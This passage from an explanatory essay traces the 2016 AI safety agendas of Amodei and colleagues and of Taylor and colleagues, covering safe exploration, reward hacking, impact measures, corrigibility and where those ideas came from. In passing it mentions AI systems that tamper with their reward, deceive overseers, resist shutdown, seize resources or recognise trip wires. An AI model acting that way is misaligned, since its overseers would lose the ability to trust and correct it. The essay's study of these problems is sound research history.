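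Safe exploration is the problem that earlier alignment proposals had discussed least. A common way to explore is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise. If a robot acts at random 5% of the time, and one random action in 1,000 would break it, it will break about once every 20,000 actions, or every 33 minutes at ten actions a second. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but such rules work only for dangers they have thought of. Alternatives include exploring in simulation and exploring only where a trusted policy could still recover.

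For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to often perform well on new data and to detect when it was performing badly. They proposed training a speech recognizer on a standard dataset and checking whether its confidence stayed accurate on noisy or accented speech, even if its transcriptions got worse.

### MIRI's eight topics

Taylor and colleagues looked further ahead in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, also from 2016. Each of their topics concerns giving a system the right goal, limiting the damage from a wrong one, or both.

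| Topic | Aim | Example of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data don't settle a case, and ask | A tank classifier has never seen one of the two kinds of tank on a cloudy day |
| Robust human imitation | Do what a trusted person would do after some thought | Imitating an engineer may be harder than doing the engineering |
| Informed oversight | Act in ways that an overseer can assess accurately | Copying a novel is easier than detecting the copying |
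| Generalizable environmental goals | Pursue a state of the world and not a sensor reading | A picture of a sandwich fools the camera |
| Conservative concepts | Exclude strange cases that technically qualify | Tiny screwdrivers are cheaper to make |
| Impact measures | Penalize side effects but not intended effects | A system builds a house, then keeps the owner out to reduce its impact |
| Mild optimization | Stop when the goal is achieved well enough | Asked for 1,234,567 paperclips, a system makes as many as it can, to be sure |
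| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove the usual reasons to deceive people or seize resources | A value learner that becomes confident in the wrong values regains those reasons |

Their approach to the sandwich problem shows how early this work was. A person puts a sandwich in the room, and the system records the resulting state $G$ of its world model. A function $\varphi$ reduces each state to a few features, and the utility of a state $S$ is higher the closer it is to $G$:

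$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2$$

If the features have to predict future observations, a printed picture of a sandwich will score badly, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. But a system inside Ring and Orseau's delusion box would always see a perfect sandwich from every angle. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggested features that can change only slowly. Just before the system enters the box, it could still back out and find no sandwich, so its features should be far from those of a real sandwich. If that distance is 10 and features can move by at most 1 per step, then on the first step inside the box they are still at least 9 away from those of a real sandwich.

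This is clever, but limiting each step doesn't stop the features from drifting the rest of the way over the next nine. Taylor and colleagues presented the idea as something to explore and said it still needed formal work.

### Different standards of success

The two agendas overlap a lot. Taylor and colleagues wrote that inductive ambiguity identification and robustness to distributional change were the same technical challenge. Informed oversight is also similar to scalable oversight, but informed oversight deals with systems that may be complex and deceptive, while scalable oversight deals with feedback that takes a lot of resources to provide.

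The two papers differ more on what would count as a solution. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that after a certain period a system "makes zero significant mistakes". They considered conformal prediction insufficient. This method gives a set of possible answers and can guarantee, under certain assumptions, that the right one is in the set about 95% of the time. At that rate, the right answer would be missing about 50,000 times in a million decisions. The speech test in *Concrete Problems* is less demanding, because a recognizer could pass it while making many mistakes, as long as its confidence stayed accurate on noisy or accented speech.

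Taylor and colleagues also ruled out any long-term solution that depends on a system not knowing some discoverable fact. That excludes trip wires, which Amodei and colleagues had recommended while admitting that a capable agent might recognize them. It also excludes their suggestion of hiding from an agent how its reward is produced.

A method that passes today's experiments may fail on a more capable system, perhaps without warning. But requiring zero mistakes left experimenters little to test, since the known methods that came close worked only for very simple sets of hypotheses. The lower standard of passing current experiments was more useful in 2016 because people could find out whether they had met it.

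### Which ideas have a documented history

The agendas shared contributors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that these were the right problems. Christiano co-wrote one, and Taylor and colleagues thanked him for "seeding many of the initial ideas" in the other. They also thanked Amodei and Olah.

The table shows where ideas from before 2016 appear in the two agendas and gives each idea's current name. A documented link means the agenda cites the earlier work or shares an author with it.

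| Earlier idea | In the agendas of 2016 | Present name | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that seize their reward signal (Ring and Orseau, Dewey) | Reward hacking; generalizable environmental goals | Reward hacking, reward tampering | Documented: both agendas cite this work |
| Rare human judgements (Christiano) | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Documented: shared author and citation |
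| Approval-directed agents (Christiano) | Informed oversight; robust human imitation | Scalable oversight, process supervision | Documented: citation and acknowledgement |
| Rewards learned from ratings (Daniel and colleagues) | A method for scalable oversight | Reward modelling, RLHF | Documented: citation |
| Preferences of inconsistent people (Evans and colleagues) | Part of robust human imitation | Preference learning | Documented: citation |
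| Models that fail on similar-looking data (Steinhardt) | Distributional shift | Distribution shift | Documented: shared author and citation |
| Low-impact agents (Armstrong) | Side effects; impact measures | Side effects, impact measures | Documented: citation |
| An agent that accepts shutdown (Yudkowsky) | Averting instrumental incentives | Corrigibility | Documented: shared author |
| "Context change" (Yudkowsky) | Distributional shift | Distribution shift | Resemblance: Amodei and Steinhardt heard the argument in 2013 but did not cite it |
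| Agents selected for approval that want something else (Christiano) | No entry | Goal misgeneralization, inner alignment | Resemblance |

The last row shows the most important gap. Amodei and colleagues came close to the problem in a footnote, where they noted that sub-agents might not serve the real goals of the agent that delegates work to them, just as that agent might not serve its makers' goals. They called the analogy intriguing but did not add it to their list.

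### Would machine learning have got there anyway?

The table shows where ideas came from, but not what would have happened without those sources. Someone who cites an essay might have reached the same idea a year later without reading it.

The researchers' own acknowledgments are evidence that the early writing influenced later work. Amodei and colleagues said that informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano had inspired parts of their paper, and that their discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning drew heavily on one of Christiano's essays. Christiano then led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, and the MONA paper still credited his 2014 essay in 2025. People also carried the ideas into new organizations. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Amodei helped to found Anthropic and Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, both in 2021.

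Research on robustness and safe exploration would almost certainly have continued without any essays about superintelligence. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples while studying how vision networks work, and statisticians had been correcting for covariate shift since at least 2000. There were already surveys of safe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues called arguably the most studied of their five problems.

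It is harder to judge how much safety research contributed to feedback training. Knox and Stone, Akrour and colleagues, and Daniel and colleagues had all trained agents on human judgements for reasons other than long-term safety. *Concrete Problems* says that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably be useful regardless of safety. Companies also had a commercial reason to want chatbots that people rate highly. Somebody would probably have combined human comparisons with deep networks before long, but safety researchers were among those who did it in 2017 and may have brought it forward by some years.

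The early proposals most plausibly influenced later work on problems where machine learning had little literature of its own and no product depended on an answer. Amodei and colleagues found much less prior work on side effects and reward hacking than on exploration and distributional shift. There was also little prior work on systems that might deceive their overseers or agents that resist shutdown. In 2016, hardly any commercial system was capable enough to make these problems urgent. But being early didn't guarantee influence, and "mild optimization" and "conservative concepts" are much less familiar terms today than "reward hacking".

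The effect of the money is hard to assess for similar reasons. Open Philanthropy later reported the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organized or attended. It believed that the programme had made safety research seem more legitimate and had led researchers in neighbouring fields to consider it, but was uncertain how large these benefits were, or how much of them its own grant had caused. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students to work on safety and alignment, about five times his first grant. The first grant may have drawn him into the field, or the institute may have found someone who was already interested.
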